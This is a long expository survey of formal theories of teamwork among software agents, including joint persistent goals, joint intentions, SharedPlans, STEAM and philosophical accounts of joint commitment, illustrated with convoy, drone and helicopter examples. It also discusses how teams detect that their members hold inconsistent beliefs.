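The three dots in the theorem stand for an extra condition guaranteeing that x does not change its mind about p being impossible. The fourth theorem is the same result for an agent who privately discovers that p has been achieved. The fifth applies the fourth to the convoy. Once B knows his way home, he is committed to making this mutually believed, for example by signalling, and cannot ignore A and drive home.

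Together these theorems imply a duty to inform. A member who learns that the goal is settled stops working on it, but becomes committed to making it mutually believed in the team that the goal is settled. Before Tambe's helicopter pilots had such a rule, one of them destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company was evading but did not tell the others, who then planned a long detour to avoid it.

This duty is fulfilled only when the two mutually believe that the goal is settled, so sending a message is not enough. Levesque and colleagues compare this with a contract, which requires one to do the work and be prepared to show the other party that it is done. They suggest that this is why contracts normally name concrete deliverables, and why it would be odd to contract with someone merely to think about something.

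### The convoy again

Let p be "A has led and B has followed until B knows his way home". The table shows the drivers on a trip where everything goes well.

| Moment | A believes | B believes | Joint persistent goal | What keeps them together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree and set off | B needs leading, and both want to finish | The same | Holds | Both goals, and mutual belief in them |
| A takes an unexpected turn | As before | A may be lost | Lapses for the moment | B has settled nothing, so he must keep following |
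| B recognises his street | B still needs leading | He knows the way, and A does not know this | Over | B's commitment to tell A, and A's goal of leading him |
| B flashes his lights, and A sees | B knows the way | A may not have seen | Over | B's commitment to tell A |
| They pull up side by side, and B points to his house | They mutually believe that B knows the way | The same | Over | Nothing, since both are free |

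In the second row, B wonders whether A is lost. While he wonders, he does not believe that A still wants to finish the convoy, because a lost driver would have had to drop that goal. So they no longer have a mutual goal, and strictly speaking the joint persistent goal has lapsed, although nobody has discovered anything. But the UNTIL clause that became true when they set off is still in force. B does not believe that the convoy is finished or hopeless, so he has to go on wanting to complete it. The joint persistent goal is like a signature on a contract, which creates obligations that last after the signing.

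The same holds if A is the one who realises that he does not know where B lives. He drops the goal of leading B home and the joint persistent goal is over, but he now has to let B know rather than speed off.

The considerate drivers also do better when B pulls over with engine trouble. B was committed to signalling if he found his way, so after a minute or so without a signal, A has some reason to think that B has not found it, and should turn back. In the original convoy, A could not have inferred this from B's silence.

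However, the duty to inform can fail in a case that the theorems as printed do not seem to cover. Suppose that B sounds his horn, assumes A has heard it, and drives home, but A has the radio on and hears nothing. B now wrongly believes that they mutually believe he knows the way. An agent can have a persistent goal only while believing that the goal has not been reached, so B has no persistent goal of telling A, even though A still does not know. B has left the job unfinished without breaking any rule, like the parcel robot that mistook another desk for Ana's.

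### Joint intention

A joint persistent goal concerns an outcome. A joint intention concerns an action that the team does together, and Levesque and colleagues build it in the same way that they built an individual intention from a persistent goal:

(JI x y a q) = (JPG x y (DONE x y AWARE?;a) q)

where AWARE = (UNTIL (DONE x y a) (MB x y (DOING x y a)))

This means x and y are jointly committed to having done action a and to having mutually believed throughout that they were doing it. (The question mark followed by a semicolon means that the condition AWARE holds when the action begins.) If B loses A in traffic, happens to end up behind him again, and follows his car home without recognising it, they have not carried out a joint intention, even though A led and B followed.

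The action usually has parts for each member, such as leading and following. Both members are committed to the whole, which has several consequences:

- Neither will deliberately do anything that makes the other's part impossible.
- If x has done its part and sees y struggling, x will want to do its part again so that the whole comes out right.
- If x discovers that y cannot do its part, x may refuse to do its own, even though it still could.
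- If they take turns, each has to make sure that the other knows when its turn has come.

In a joint intention, each member is committed to the joint action, including its own part. This does not imply that each member intends to do its part alone. Lifting one end of a piano alone is useless, and for a general who needs an ally, attacking alone is worse than not attacking.

Because team members must mutually believe throughout that they are acting together, Levesque and colleagues expect them to give a signal such as "ready" at the start, and small confirmations such as "uh-huh" along the way so that the initial mutual belief does not fade. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Confirmations and Joint Action*, applied this to people working through a task in conversation. They argued that theories which explain dialogue by the speakers' plans cannot by themselves account for how often people confirm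 what they have heard. They proposed instead that the speakers jointly intend to accomplish the task, and confirm to maintain the required beliefs. A companion paper, Levesque's *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity*, extends the explanation to elaborations, requests for clarification and words that mark the order of steps.

This is some evidence for the theory, but both papers derive patterns that an experiment had already recorded, which is easier than predicting new ones. A listener might also say "uh-huh" just to check that the line is working.

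### Entering and leaving a team

The definitions describe a commitment that already exists. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts* (1996), explain how two programs can create one by exchanging messages. For example, B asks A to lead him home. By asking, B takes on a team member's duties, so he must tell A if he later finds that he knows the way. A has no duties yet. If A refuses, B is free again. If A confirms, A becomes committed too, and the two interlocking commitments form a joint persistent goal.

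In Smith and Cohen's account of requests, B wants A to lead him but is fully committed only to A's understanding the request. B must therefore try again if the message does not get through, but he may drop the matter if A understands and refuses.

Ending a joint commitment also takes two messages. When A reports that the job is done and B believes it, neither has any reason to go on working. But they do not yet mutually believe that the job is done, because A has not heard that B accepts the report. B has to confirm this before the team can disband. If B instead replies that the job is not done, the joint commitment stays in force and they continue. Smith and Cohen's proofs assume that speakers are sincere and, to establish mutual belief, that messages arrive.

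*Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 1998) contrasts this with help that creates no team. A bystander sees someone laden with packages struggling with a door, says "Let me help you" and reaches for the handle. He is committed to opening the door only as long as he believes that she wants it open. If he stops believing this, he can quit without telling her, and he need not report success either. She has no duty to tell him if she changes her mind. Smith and colleagues call such a commitment fragile. It is adequate for opening a door, but few agents would want to rely on it for a job that takes a long time or costs a lot.

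Both protocols also assume that the two agents interpret the agreed goal in the same way. This assumption is reasonable for programs with a common vocabulary, but less so for people working with language models. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* warns that writing a goal down does not ensure that everyone interprets it compatibly or that the written version stays current.

### What the 1991 paper adds

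The 1990 definition of a weak goal does not include the reason q. Suppose B hears on the radio that his street is flooded and no longer wants to go home. The convoy is neither finished nor impossible, so B counts as "still working". He must keep wanting to complete it until he and A mutually believe that the reason has lapsed, but he has no goal of telling A this.

Smith and Cohen's version has a fourth state, in which x believes that q is false and wants the two agents to mutually believe this. This state probably comes from Cohen and Levesque's "Teamwork" (1991), since Smith and Cohen cite both that paper and the 1990 paper for the details, and the 1990 formula lacks it. Later papers mostly use the four-state version and call it a "weak achievement goal". Smith and Cohen also credit "Teamwork" with a proof that a joint persistent goal implies a stronger version of the weak goal, in which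 the wish to finish the task or to inform the partner is persistent.

Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, is less impressed. He finds only one extension of the earlier paper, an analysis of joint actions that consist of a sequence of steps, and objects that the formulas are far from any working machine and add little to common sense. Smith and Cohen had already answered part of this by explaining that the formulas are a specification for designers, and that agents are not supposed to reason with them directly. Tambe used them in this way, and his rules ran in simulated helicopters and robot soccer players. Common sense is also not a sufficient guide, since someone relying on it would probably have accepted the definition that Kautz refuted.

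### When members cannot agree

For simplicity, Levesque and colleagues assume that an agent that comes to think p is unachievable never changes its mind, and that the members can always reach the correct mutual belief about p. They acknowledge that these assumptions restrict joint persistent goals to cases where the members will eventually agree on whether the goal has been achieved or is impossible.

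The second assumption is doubtful for any team that communicates over an unreliable channel, as the coordinated attack showed. Friedenberg and Halpern's weaker condition might also be enough here, since what matters is what each driver believes whenever he is driving for the convoy. But their theorem is about members doing their parts, and someone would still have to work out what it implies about stopping.

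Joint commitment brings disagreements into the open but cannot settle them, even when the channel is perfect. In the earlier example, the robot believes the table has arrived, while its three teammates believe it has not. The robot is committed to making the arrival mutually believed, so it tells them. The definition does not require them to accept this, and they should not if their own sensors show that the table is two metres short. The robot has a duty to bring them round to its own belief, whether or not that belief is true. If the robot is wrong, somebody has to change its mind, but under the definition nobody has a reason to do so.

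Levesque and colleagues suggest using q as an escape clause. The team could choose a q that becomes false if the members have an unresolvable disagreement or an expiry date passes. Once the members mutually believe that q is false, they have agreed to dissolve the commitment, whatever the status of p. Agreeing that they disagree is often easier than agreeing on who is right. Agreeing that an expiry date has passed is easier still if they have a common clock, because each member can see that time is up without hearing from the others.

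The definition gives the wrong result when a member simply quits. Suppose that B decides halfway home that he would rather go to the cinema, and turns off without telling A. Intuitively, B has broken a joint commitment, but Smith and Cohen admit in a footnote that under their model there never was one. The cause is the same as in the failed definition. The UNTIL clause covers the whole future, so if B quits at noon, the clause was already false at eleven. This is a defect, because A had every reason to rely on B and the theory cannot represent the fact that B let him down. In 1996 Smith and Cohen were still working on a remedy.

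*A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, a philosophical account of joint commitment, handles this case more naturally. On that account, the parties have obligations to one another, and a person who wants to leave a joint activity early needs the others to agree. So B could go to the cinema if A agreed, but would wrong A by going without that agreement. In the theory of Levesque and colleagues, B's preference for a film is not a ground for leaving unless q covers it. If B discovers that he knows his way home, however, he can leave without A's permission, provided they share the belief that he knows the way.

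### Why keep going when a teammate may have stopped

A team member must keep working even if it suspects that a teammate has already found the goal to be settled and is about to say so. Levesque and colleagues give two reasons why this is rational, even though some effort may be wasted. First, the member knows that its teammate is committed to telling it if its effort is pointless, so it will not waste effort forever. Second, if every member stopped at the first doubt, the joint action would fail. They compare the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does best by looking after himself, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

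The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is rather loose. In that game, you do better by defecting even if you are certain that the other player will cooperate, but A has no wish to abandon B if he is certain that B is still following him. He is tempted to stop only by the thought that B may have stopped. Persistence is therefore easier to defend here, because a credible promise to inform the other driver removes most of the temptation.

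The promise is less useful if the teammate may be unable to keep it. In another of Tambe's early exercises, a scout flew ahead of its company and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. A commitment that ends only in mutual belief does not prevent this, because the crashed scout cannot believe anything. The company would need a time limit or some way of noticing the crash.

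The theory also allows for only one kind of doubt. A may wonder whether B has found his way but not yet managed to signal, because the weak goal covers that case. But if A wonders whether B ever meant to keep to the agreement, they do not mutually believe that both have the weak goal, so they have no joint commitment, even if B is entirely sincere. The joint commitment also fails if A merely believes that B believes that A is suspicious. Levesque and colleagues apply this to international treaties, which usually depend on ways of verifying each side's compliance. Their definition specifies what the parties would have to establish about each other, but they concede that it offers no way of detecting deception.

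## Which beliefs a team must share

Teammates can disagree about most things without harming the team. One of the robots carrying the table may think the floor is wet and another that it is dry, but the table still arrives as long as both keep their grip. A joint persistent goal requires shared beliefs about only a few matters: whether the members have reached the goal, whether they still can, whether their reason for it still holds, and whether each of them is still committed. Later theories added to this list because agents can agree on all of these matters and still interfere with each other.

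### What each theory requires

Two programs controlling an electricity network might both have the goal of restoring power to a district after a fault, but one opens a switch to isolate the fault while the other closes it to bring back the supply. They agree that the goal is still to be achieved and worth pursuing, yet they make no progress. Under Jennings's joint responsibility, members must agree on a plan as well as a goal, which guards against this. If they discover that the plan has failed but the goal is still within reach, they need a new plan and have no reason to disband.

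Jennings built these rules into GRATE*, a program with two layers. The lower layer does an agent's own work, such as diagnosing a fault, and the upper layer determines how the agent should behave towards the others. In electricity management, GRATE* agents did significantly better than both selfish agents and agents with only individual intentions. But the agents with only individual intentions lacked both a joint goal and an agreed plan, so comparing them with GRATE* agents does not show how much the plan added.

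Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, use a dinner to work out how much of a plan everyone has to know. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. They must mutually believe that this is the arrangement, and both must know how they are going to make the dessert. Dan does not have to know how Kate makes the appetiser. The definitions capture this by where they place "there is a recipe R":

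- Kate's own plan: ∃R FIP(Kate, appetiser, R)
- What Kate and Dan share: MB(∃R [CBA(Kate, appetiser, R) ∧ FIP(Kate, appetiser, R)])

FIP means that Kate has a full individual plan using recipe R, and CBA means that she can bring about the appetiser with it. Kate has picked a particular recipe, but Dan believes only that she has some recipe that will work. He needs to believe both that Kate can make the appetiser and that she thinks she can. Neither belief implies the other, since a good cook may lack confidence and a bad cook may be confident.

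Kate and Dan may also have different reasons for cooking together. She may be hungry, while he wants company. The joint persistent goal allows only one reason, q, and they are both released from the goal if q no longer holds. If Kate fills up on bread, Dan still wants company, so whether they are released depends on whether her hunger was q.

Few groups have a plan this complete when they start. In what Grosz and Kraus call a partial SharedPlan, the members mutually believe that a recipe exists, but have settled only some of its steps and have a plan for settling the rest. For a step that nobody has taken on, they only need to mutually believe that someone could do it and that all of them are considering whether to commit to getting it done. They must therefore share more beliefs as the plan fills in. The plan can be complete without any one person knowing all of it.

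Tambe built STEAM from joint intentions, arranged in a hierarchy much like a SharedPlan. The team forms a joint intention for the whole mission and another for each team plan within it, so its members must agree on when every team plan starts and ends. When a step belongs to one teammate, the others need to know only whether that teammate intends to do it and still can.

Each STEAM agent keeps its private beliefs separate from a "team state", which holds what the agent thinks the team mutually believes, such as the coordinates of a landing zone. Only a team plan can change the team state. But the agents have no shared memory, so each has its own copy of the team state, and the copies can diverge.

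| Theory | What members must mutually believe | What they may differ about |
|---|---|---|
| Joint intentions | Whether the goal is open, possible and worth pursuing, and that all are committed to it | The method |
| Joint responsibility | The same, plus the agreed plan and whether it still works | How each does its own step |
| SharedPlans | The recipe as far as they have settled it, who does each step, that they are able to, and that all are committed to the whole | The details of other members' steps, and reasons for taking part |
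| STEAM | The start and end of each team plan, among those carrying it out | Individual plans, and the details of other sub-teams' work |

### A test for single beliefs

We can turn STEAM's requirement into a test. Each member starts and stops a team plan according to its own beliefs about the plan's selection and termination conditions.

1. Let c be a termination condition of P. If A believes c and B does not, A leaves P while B stays in it, and they are following different team plans.
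2. Let s be a selection condition of the next team plan. If A believes s and B does not, A can start that plan and B cannot.
3. Let b be a belief that is not a condition of any team plan. Whatever A and B think about b, it does not make them start or stop a team plan at different times.

A belief must be shared if it is a selection or termination condition of a team plan. When Kaminka and Tambe monitor a team, they use the teamwork model to identify these beliefs and count any difference in them as a failure. Other beliefs can matter indirectly, as evidence. For example, different position readings between two pilots count as a failure only if they lead one pilot to conclude that it has reached the way-point and the other to conclude that it has not.

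Members must do more than avoid contradicting each other, because a member with no opinion about c carries on with P just like a member that denies c. They must also agree on which plan they chose, since agents with identical beliefs may choose differently when two team plans are available and equally good. STEAM treats such a choice as a sign that the members may not be jointly committed.

Selection conditions matter mainly when the team starts an activity. Once all the pilots are waiting at the way-point, for example, it no longer matters much if one of them forgets how it knew they had arrived. This fits Friedenberg and Halpern's view that the beliefs that count are the ones members hold when they act.

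The derivation shows only that each member must believe c. If every pilot sees the way-point at the same moment, they will switch plans together without any beliefs about each other's beliefs. The requirement of mutual belief comes from the theory of joint intentions, in which members must also be able to count on one another.

### The test applied to a flood mission

Suppose that two carrier drones and a scout are taking medicine to a village cut off by a flood. Their team plans are:

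- **Relieve the village:** the whole mission. It ends when the medicine has arrived, when the village no longer needs it, or when the base orders the drones home.
- **Fly to the bridge:** ends when they reach the bridge.
- **Wait at the bridge:** starts when they reach the bridge, and ends when the scout reports a dry landing site. Meanwhile the carriers sit on the ground and the scout searches.
- **Deliver:** starts when the scout reports a site, and ends when the medicine is on the ground.

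| Belief | Its place in the plans | Must they share it? |
|---|---|---|
| We have reached the bridge | Ends one team plan and starts another | Yes |
| The village still needs the medicine | Its falsity ends the mission | Yes |
| The base has ordered us home | Ends the mission | Yes |
| The scout has reported a dry site | Ends "wait" and starts "deliver" | Yes |
| The wind is from the west | Affects only how each drone steers | No |
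| It is best to search upstream first | Belongs to the scout's individual plan | No |
| The flood will go down by Friday | None | No |
| The dry site is the school field | A detail of "deliver" | Borderline |
| Carrier 2's battery is too low to reach the village | Depends on whether the team needs carrier 2 | Borderline |

If one carrier thinks the site is the school field and the other thinks it is the churchyard, both are carrying out "deliver", so the test detects no problem, but the medicine ends up in two places. Tambe's scouts had a similar problem, because the company needed to know where the enemy was as well as that the scouting was over. STEAM deals with this by letting the designer declare that a later plan depends on a particular piece of information.

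In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Grosz and Hunsberger treat such details as part of what the members intend. If we have agreed to make dinner, I must not decide on my own that we are making it at Martha's house while you decide on Larry's. They propose that members may update an intention about the group's activity only in line with a group decision. For the drones, this means that "deliver to the school field" and "deliver to the churchyard" are different team plans, and the test then gives the right answer. The test works only if the plan's description includes every detail on which the members have to match. If the village can use medicine at either site, the carriers can safely have different sites in mind.

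Whether the battery matters depends on how the carriers' roles combine. STEAM lets a designer specify three relations between a team plan and the roles within it:

- **AND:** the team plan needs every role. If the village needs both parcels, Deliver ⇔ (carrier 1 ∧ carrier 2).
- **OR:** any one role is enough. If either parcel will do, Deliver ⇔ (carrier 1 ∨ carrier 2).
- **Role dependency:** one member can perform its role only if another performs its own. Carrier 1 ⇒ scout means that carrier 1 cannot deliver unless the scout finds a site.

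A designer can combine these. When helicopters fly in formation, any of them could complete the flight, but they all depend on the leader. The team can therefore still achieve its plan after losing a follower, but not after losing the leader.

Under AND, delivery needs both carriers, so carrier 2's low battery makes it impossible. That is a termination condition, and the drones must share the belief that the battery is low. Under OR, carrier 1 can deliver its parcel without knowing about the battery, but if it later breaks down, it will wrongly expect carrier 2 to finish the job. STEAM requires members to keep track of whether their teammates can still do their parts, and SharedPlans would require mutual belief in carrier 2's ability from the moment it took on the task. Sharing the belief therefore seems wise under OR too, even though the test does not require it yet.

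Which beliefs a team must share also depends on which plans the designer has made team plans. STEAM can even set this during the mission, because it labels each plan as being carried out by the team, a sub-team or a single agent. A belief about the landing site may therefore concern all three drones on one trip and only one of them on the next.

### Differences a team may agree to have

Some team plans work only if members do different things, as when one helicopter scouts ahead while the others wait. Kaminka and Tambe describe such cases as agreeing to disagree, because the members agree on a higher-level plan that allows or requires them to differ at lower levels.

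Team members' individual plans need not agree, but an unusual one can still reveal a fault. In one of Kaminka and Tambe's examples, a pilot failed to process its mission statement properly and hovered over the base while its two teammates flew off. All three had selected the same team plan, so comparing team plans could not reveal the problem. The hovering pilot detected it by comparing its individual plan with that of a teammate in the same role. Kaminka and Tambe warn that this method sometimes raises false alarms, and that what counts as similar varies from one task to another.

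A larger team can also divide into sub-teams with team plans of their own. Kaminka and Tambe's eleven simulated soccer players formed four groups: goalies, defenders, midfielders and attackers. Every player had to agree on the plan "play". At the next level down, a defender had to have the same plan as the other defenders and a different plan from the attackers. If an attacker stayed in its own half of the field, its teammates had reason to suspect that it mistakenly believed it was a defender.

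Sub-teams also reduce the number of agents that have to share a belief, which partly answers a common complaint about these theories. *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) objects that in large, widely distributed systems, establishing a joint belief takes so much communication that it is more likely to be a bottleneck than an advantage. It adds that replanning in STEAM makes this worse, because all the members have to commit again. But STEAM can limit both the shared beliefs and the replanning to a sub-team when a problem affects only that sub-team. The objection still applies to conditions that end the whole mission, because every member has to know about them. Tambe's largest team had sixteen pilots, so his results are weak evidence about teams of thousands.

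In some tasks, it is a fault for two members to do the same thing. In one version of the helicopters' attack, pilots take turns rising from behind a hill to shoot, and no two may shoot at once. To monitor this rule, Kaminka and Tambe reverse their usual comparison and treat a match between two pilots' plans as a sign of failure.

The pilots must still agree about whose turn it is to shoot. If each believes it is its own turn, they have contradictory beliefs but identical plans. The test will not detect this conflict because shooting is an individual plan. A designer therefore has to add the beliefs that turn-taking depends on to those the test identifies.

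Conflicts over resources are harder to anticipate. Kate may plan to use all the mushrooms in the house without knowing that Dan's lasagne needs some. Each has a good individual plan, and they agree on everything that a SharedPlan requires. Grosz and Kraus acknowledge that their definitions allow this. To rule it out, Kate would have to work out every way Dan might cook, or they would have to keep telling each other everything, and neither is practical. Grosz and Kraus leave it to designers to decide what else members should share, depending on how much harm an undetected conflict would do.

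### Bratman: intentions that mesh

Some accounts of acting together do not start from a list of beliefs the team must share. To compare them, suppose carrier 1 comes to believe the village no longer needs the medicine, while carrier 2 believes it does. Under the joint persistent goal, carrier 1 stops trying to deliver it and becomes committed to telling the others why.

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared activity from ordinary intentions. Each of us intends that we do something together, and that we do it because of both our intentions and through sub-plans that mesh. Sub-plans mesh if we can carry them all out, even if they differ. Bratman also requires common knowledge, which he sometimes describes as the relevant facts being "out in the open". Roelofs's *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups* illustrates why meshing matters with two people who want to meet but cannot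 communicate. They cannot settle on a place, so they may well miss each other.

On this account, a difference in belief does harm if it prevents the sub-plans from meshing or destroys one of the intentions. The carriers can disagree about the wind or the flood. But if carrier 1 thinks the medicine is useless and so no longer intends that they deliver it, the shared intention is gone, even if carrier 2 has not noticed. Ordinary intentions do not by themselves oblige carrier 1 to tell carrier 2, so that duty would have to come from something else, such as a promise.

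Grosz and Kraus make the sub-plans mesh by requiring each member to intend that the others be able to do their parts. Suppose Kate is making the appetiser and Dan is making lasagne, but they have only one lasagne pan. Kate leaves the pan for Dan because she intends that he be able to make lasagne. If she intended only that they make dinner, she could use the pan herself, because Dan could make spaghetti instead. But she has to know that Dan needs the pan, so even this account depends on some shared beliefs.

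### Gilbert: a commitment that nobody can end alone

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", and that none of them can rescind the commitment alone. The commitment does not depend on what they privately intend. In one of her cases, two people set out to do something together and both privately lose their resolve before the end. Gilbert thinks they still jointly intend to finish until they make their change of mind public.

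Roelofs has some sympathy for this but sides with Bratman. He thinks that what survives is the two people's obligation to each other, and he wants an account of joint intention that also covers people who have not yet taken on any obligations. The 1990 definition of a joint persistent goal implies a third answer, that the two were never jointly committed, as with the driver who left the convoy for the cinema.

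Gilbert treats belief in a similar way. A group can jointly believe something that none of its members believes, if they are bound to speak and act as though it were true when they act as members. The carriers therefore still jointly believe that the village needs the medicine, even though carrier 1 privately doubts it. Carrier 1 would not be at fault for having doubts, but must keep acting on the joint belief until the group changes its position.

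Wray objects that this is acceptance, not belief, because people choose it for a purpose. Roelofs agrees that a joint belief should require most members to hold the belief themselves. For a designer, the label matters less than the danger that all three drones will deliver the medicine even though each privately thinks it is useless, because none has told the others. STEAM draws a distinction like Gilbert's between what a member believes and what it acts on as a member, since a team plan ends only when the team state changes. But a STEAM agent whose private belief would end the plan also takes on the goal of making that belief mutual, which helps prevent such useless deliveries.

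Grosz and Hunsberger think the argument over what kind of intention a group has is less important than how members change their intentions. A group decision has a public side, such as a handshake, and a private side, the intentions members then adopt. Their rule that no member may change a group intention alone would stop carrier 1 from turning back without a group decision. It cannot stop carrier 1 from changing its mind about the village, so the group still needs a way to deal with the difference in belief.

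### Singh: groups without mutual belief

Singh (1990), in *Group Intentions*, rejects the idea that mutual belief is what makes a group. An army may include pacifists and enemy spies, and still intend to win. The crew that builds the walls of a house may leave without caring about the roof. Ants may not even be aware that they belong to a colony. Singh therefore defines a group's intentions from the point of view of an outside observer:

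intends(G, p) ⇔ ∃Y [has(G, Y) ∧ leads-to(G, Y, p)]

A group's intention can be defined without mentioning beliefs. Under this definition, a group intends p if it has a strategy that is bound to bring about p whenever the group carries it out properly. The group has the strategy if each member has its own part in it. A group also has a structure, made up of rules about how its members interact, such as "all obey the commands of agent 1".

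Singh applies this to a pursuit game in which four blue agents try to surround a red one on a grid before it reaches the edge. One blue agent heads for the square above the red agent, another for the square to its right, and so on. Each blue agent intends only to occupy its own square, but together they intend to win.

Singh's strategies can include steps such as "if the village needs the medicine, deliver it; otherwise go home". The correct action depends on whether the village actually needs the medicine, not on what a carrier believes. If carrier 1 turns back and carrier 2 flies on, one of them has departed from the strategy, and the failure is that member's. An outside observer who knows whether the village needs the medicine can tell which one it is, but the carriers have to decide what to do next without knowing.

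Singh's case against mutual belief includes several more specific objections:

- **It is often unattainable.** The coordinated attack bears this out, but a team can use weaker conditions, such as belief at the time of acting.
- **It ignores structure.** Mutual belief is the same for every member, whereas each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a decision that the others cannot. This is a fair criticism of the theories available in 1990, but SharedPlans and STEAM have since added roles and sub-groups.
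- **It gives the wrong result for a group of one.** Singh thinks that a lone member would need endless beliefs about its own intention. Levesque and colleagues' first theorem answers this for agents with perfect introspection, since those beliefs then come automatically. It does not help with agents that lack introspection.

Singh still allows a role for mutual belief. He offers stronger definitions in which members know the rules that apply to them, know each other's strategies, or mutually believe that each member has its part. He concedes that a group would generally be more robust if its members were aware of it. For example, a blue agent that understood the common aim could leave its own square to stop the red agent from escaping.

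Tambe's first helicopter pilots, which relied on hand-written coordination rules, are some evidence for this concession. The rules worked well enough for two or three pilots in controlled conditions, but as the teams and missions grew, the pilots had no general basis for working out what their teammates needed to know.

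## Why inconsistent beliefs count as a failure of the team

The helicopter pilots described earlier had to change plans together at the way-point. In one run, only one of the two attackers landed there as planned. The other had a faulty sensor and never detected the way-point, so it flew on beside the scout in the formation the old plan called for.

In *What is Wrong With Us?*, Kaminka and Tambe (1998) report that the attacker still in the air could see its teammate on the ground but did not infer from this that they had reached the way-point. Neither the scout nor the landed attacker told it that anything was wrong.

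The developers collected dozens of similar reports from the helicopter simulation and from simulated robot soccer. People watching usually saw quickly that something had gone wrong, even when they could not tell what. The agents did not notice in any of the reported cases, because each assumed from its teammates' silence that they were all still working together. Kaminka and Tambe's preliminary count found that more than 30% of the reported failures involved a breakdown in the relationship between agents.

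That figure may overstate the share of relationship failures because it depends on which failures people reported. A helicopter that flies off while its teammate lands is easier to notice than three helicopters making the same mistake in good formation.

Kaminka and Tambe use "relationship" to mean a relation between the states of several agents, such as their beliefs, plans or positions. The cars in a convoy, for example, must have a common heading. The relationship fails if two cars head in different directions, but not if all of them head together toward the wrong town.

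### The argument step by step

Let p be "we have reached the way-point". The argument that the pilots failed as a team then runs as follows:

1. To carry out the plan of waiting at the way-point together, the pilots must mutually believe p.
2. If they mutually believe p, each of them believes p.
3. A pilot whose beliefs are consistent, and who believes ¬p, does not believe p.
4. The attacker that flew on has consistent beliefs and believes ¬p.
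5. So the pilots do not mutually believe p, and the state that their plan requires does not hold.

In symbols, for any member i with consistent beliefs, (BEL i ¬p) ⇒ ¬(BEL i p), and ¬(BEL i p) ⇒ ¬MB p. The same reasoning works with p and ¬p exchanged. The attacker on the ground believes p, so the team does not mutually believe ¬p either. The team therefore has no mutual belief about whether it has arrived, whichever pilot is right.

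The premise most open to dispute is that a team must have mutual belief. This premise comes from the theory of teamwork. Singh, who defines groups without mentioning beliefs, would reject it. Friedenberg and Halpern would consider only what each member believes while acting for the group. Their weaker condition gives the same result here, because all three pilots were still acting for the group.

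The argument also assumes, as Levesque and colleagues do, that each member is consistent. A language model that asserts p in one message and denies it in the next may not be. If we count it as believing both p and not-p, we can't infer from its denial that it does not believe p, so the proof does not apply. The practical problem remains, because its teammates can't rely on it any more than on a member that simply denies p.

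Mutual belief is a property of the group, so one pilot's beliefs alone are not enough to determine whether it is missing. Suppose the attacker that flew on had the same beliefs, but the other two pilots had also missed the way-point. The pilots would then no longer disagree, even though nothing about that attacker had changed. In the original run, a relation between the pilots broke down, and in this sense the failure was the team's.

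### A condition on the whole team

Kaminka and Tambe turn this into a test for a whole team. For each member i, let Bᵢ be the set of its beliefs about matters on which the team must agree. The test requires that no contradiction follows when we put all these sets together:

B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ ⊬ ⊥

Every team that has the required mutual beliefs passes the consistency test. If the team mutually believes everything in these sets, each member believes everything in the combined set. Each member's beliefs are consistent, so the combined set must be too. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one required belief is not mutual.

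Passing the consistency test does not prove that the team has mutual belief. If one attacker believes p and the other has no opinion, their combined set of beliefs is just {p}, which is consistent, but they do not mutually believe p and are carrying out different plans. Even if all three pilots believe p, each may doubt that the others do.

In the original case, the attacker with the faulty sensor may well not have known whether they had reached the way-point. In 1998, Kaminka and Tambe assumed, for the purpose of recovery, that a sensor may miss a landmark that is there but will never report one that is not. The faulty sensor's failure to report the way-point therefore left open whether they had reached it. In the 2000 version, their program infers that a pilot still following a plan believes the plan's termination conditions to be false. It therefore infers that this attacker believes they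 have not reached the way-point, which contradicts the other attacker's belief.

The attacker flies on whether its pilot is unaware of p or denies it, but the difference affects how the team should repair the failure. A pilot that is unaware of p only has to be told, whereas one that denies p may have evidence of its own and may be right.

A stricter test would also detect ignorance by requiring that, for every condition that starts or ends a team plan, either all members believe it holds or none does. This is still weaker than mutual belief because it doesn't cover what members believe about each other.

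Contradictions can also involve more than two members. Add a third robot to the earlier example of the blue door:

- Robot 1 believes that the table is at the blue door.
- Robot 2 believes that the blue door is the destination.
- Robot 3 believes that the table has not reached its destination.

Any two of these beliefs can be true together. If robots 1 and 3 are right, the destination is elsewhere, and if robots 2 and 3 are right, the table is somewhere else. But all three beliefs cannot be true, so at least one robot is wrong, and comparing the beliefs two at a time will not reveal the conflict.

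The helicopter pilots do not have this problem, because the program records each of their beliefs as either a condition, such as "way-point detected", or its negation. A set of such beliefs is contradictory only if it contains some condition and its negation, so whenever the team's beliefs are contradictory, at least two pilots contradict each other. Language-model agents exchange ordinary sentences, many of which link one fact to another, so comparing the agents in pairs may not reveal every contradiction.

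### Faults, failures and blame

Kaminka and Tambe list all eight ways three pilots can detect or miss the way-point. In six of them, some pilots detect it and others do not, and the relationship fails. Nothing is wrong if all three detect it. If all three miss it, they fly on together and will not carry out their mission, but there is no relationship failure because they agree about which plan they are following and why.

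The table compares this with some other cases. The last row is hypothetical, and the rest come from Kaminka and Tambe.

| Case | Fault in an individual | Relationship failure | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker misses the way-point | Its sensor | Yes | It flies towards the enemy instead of waiting |
| All three pilots miss the way-point | All three sensors | No | Nobody stops to wait |
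| The scout finds no enemy because there is none | None | No | The scout searches and the attackers wait indefinitely |
| One attacker does not receive the scout's call to join it | The radio link | Yes | The other two go on without it |
| One pilot detects the way-point a second before the others | None | Yes, for a second | None |

A fault is something wrong with one agent or its equipment. Kaminka (2009) writes in *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams* that intermittent faults in sensing, acting and communicating may cause agents to fail in their commitments to others. Faults can therefore cause relationship failures, but the two do not always occur together. A broken sensor makes the team disagree if only one of the three pilots has it, but not if all three have the same fault.

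The remedies also differ. Once the attacker has flown past the way-point, repairing its sensor would not tell it where its teammates are, but a message from one of them would bring it back into the plan even with the sensor still broken.

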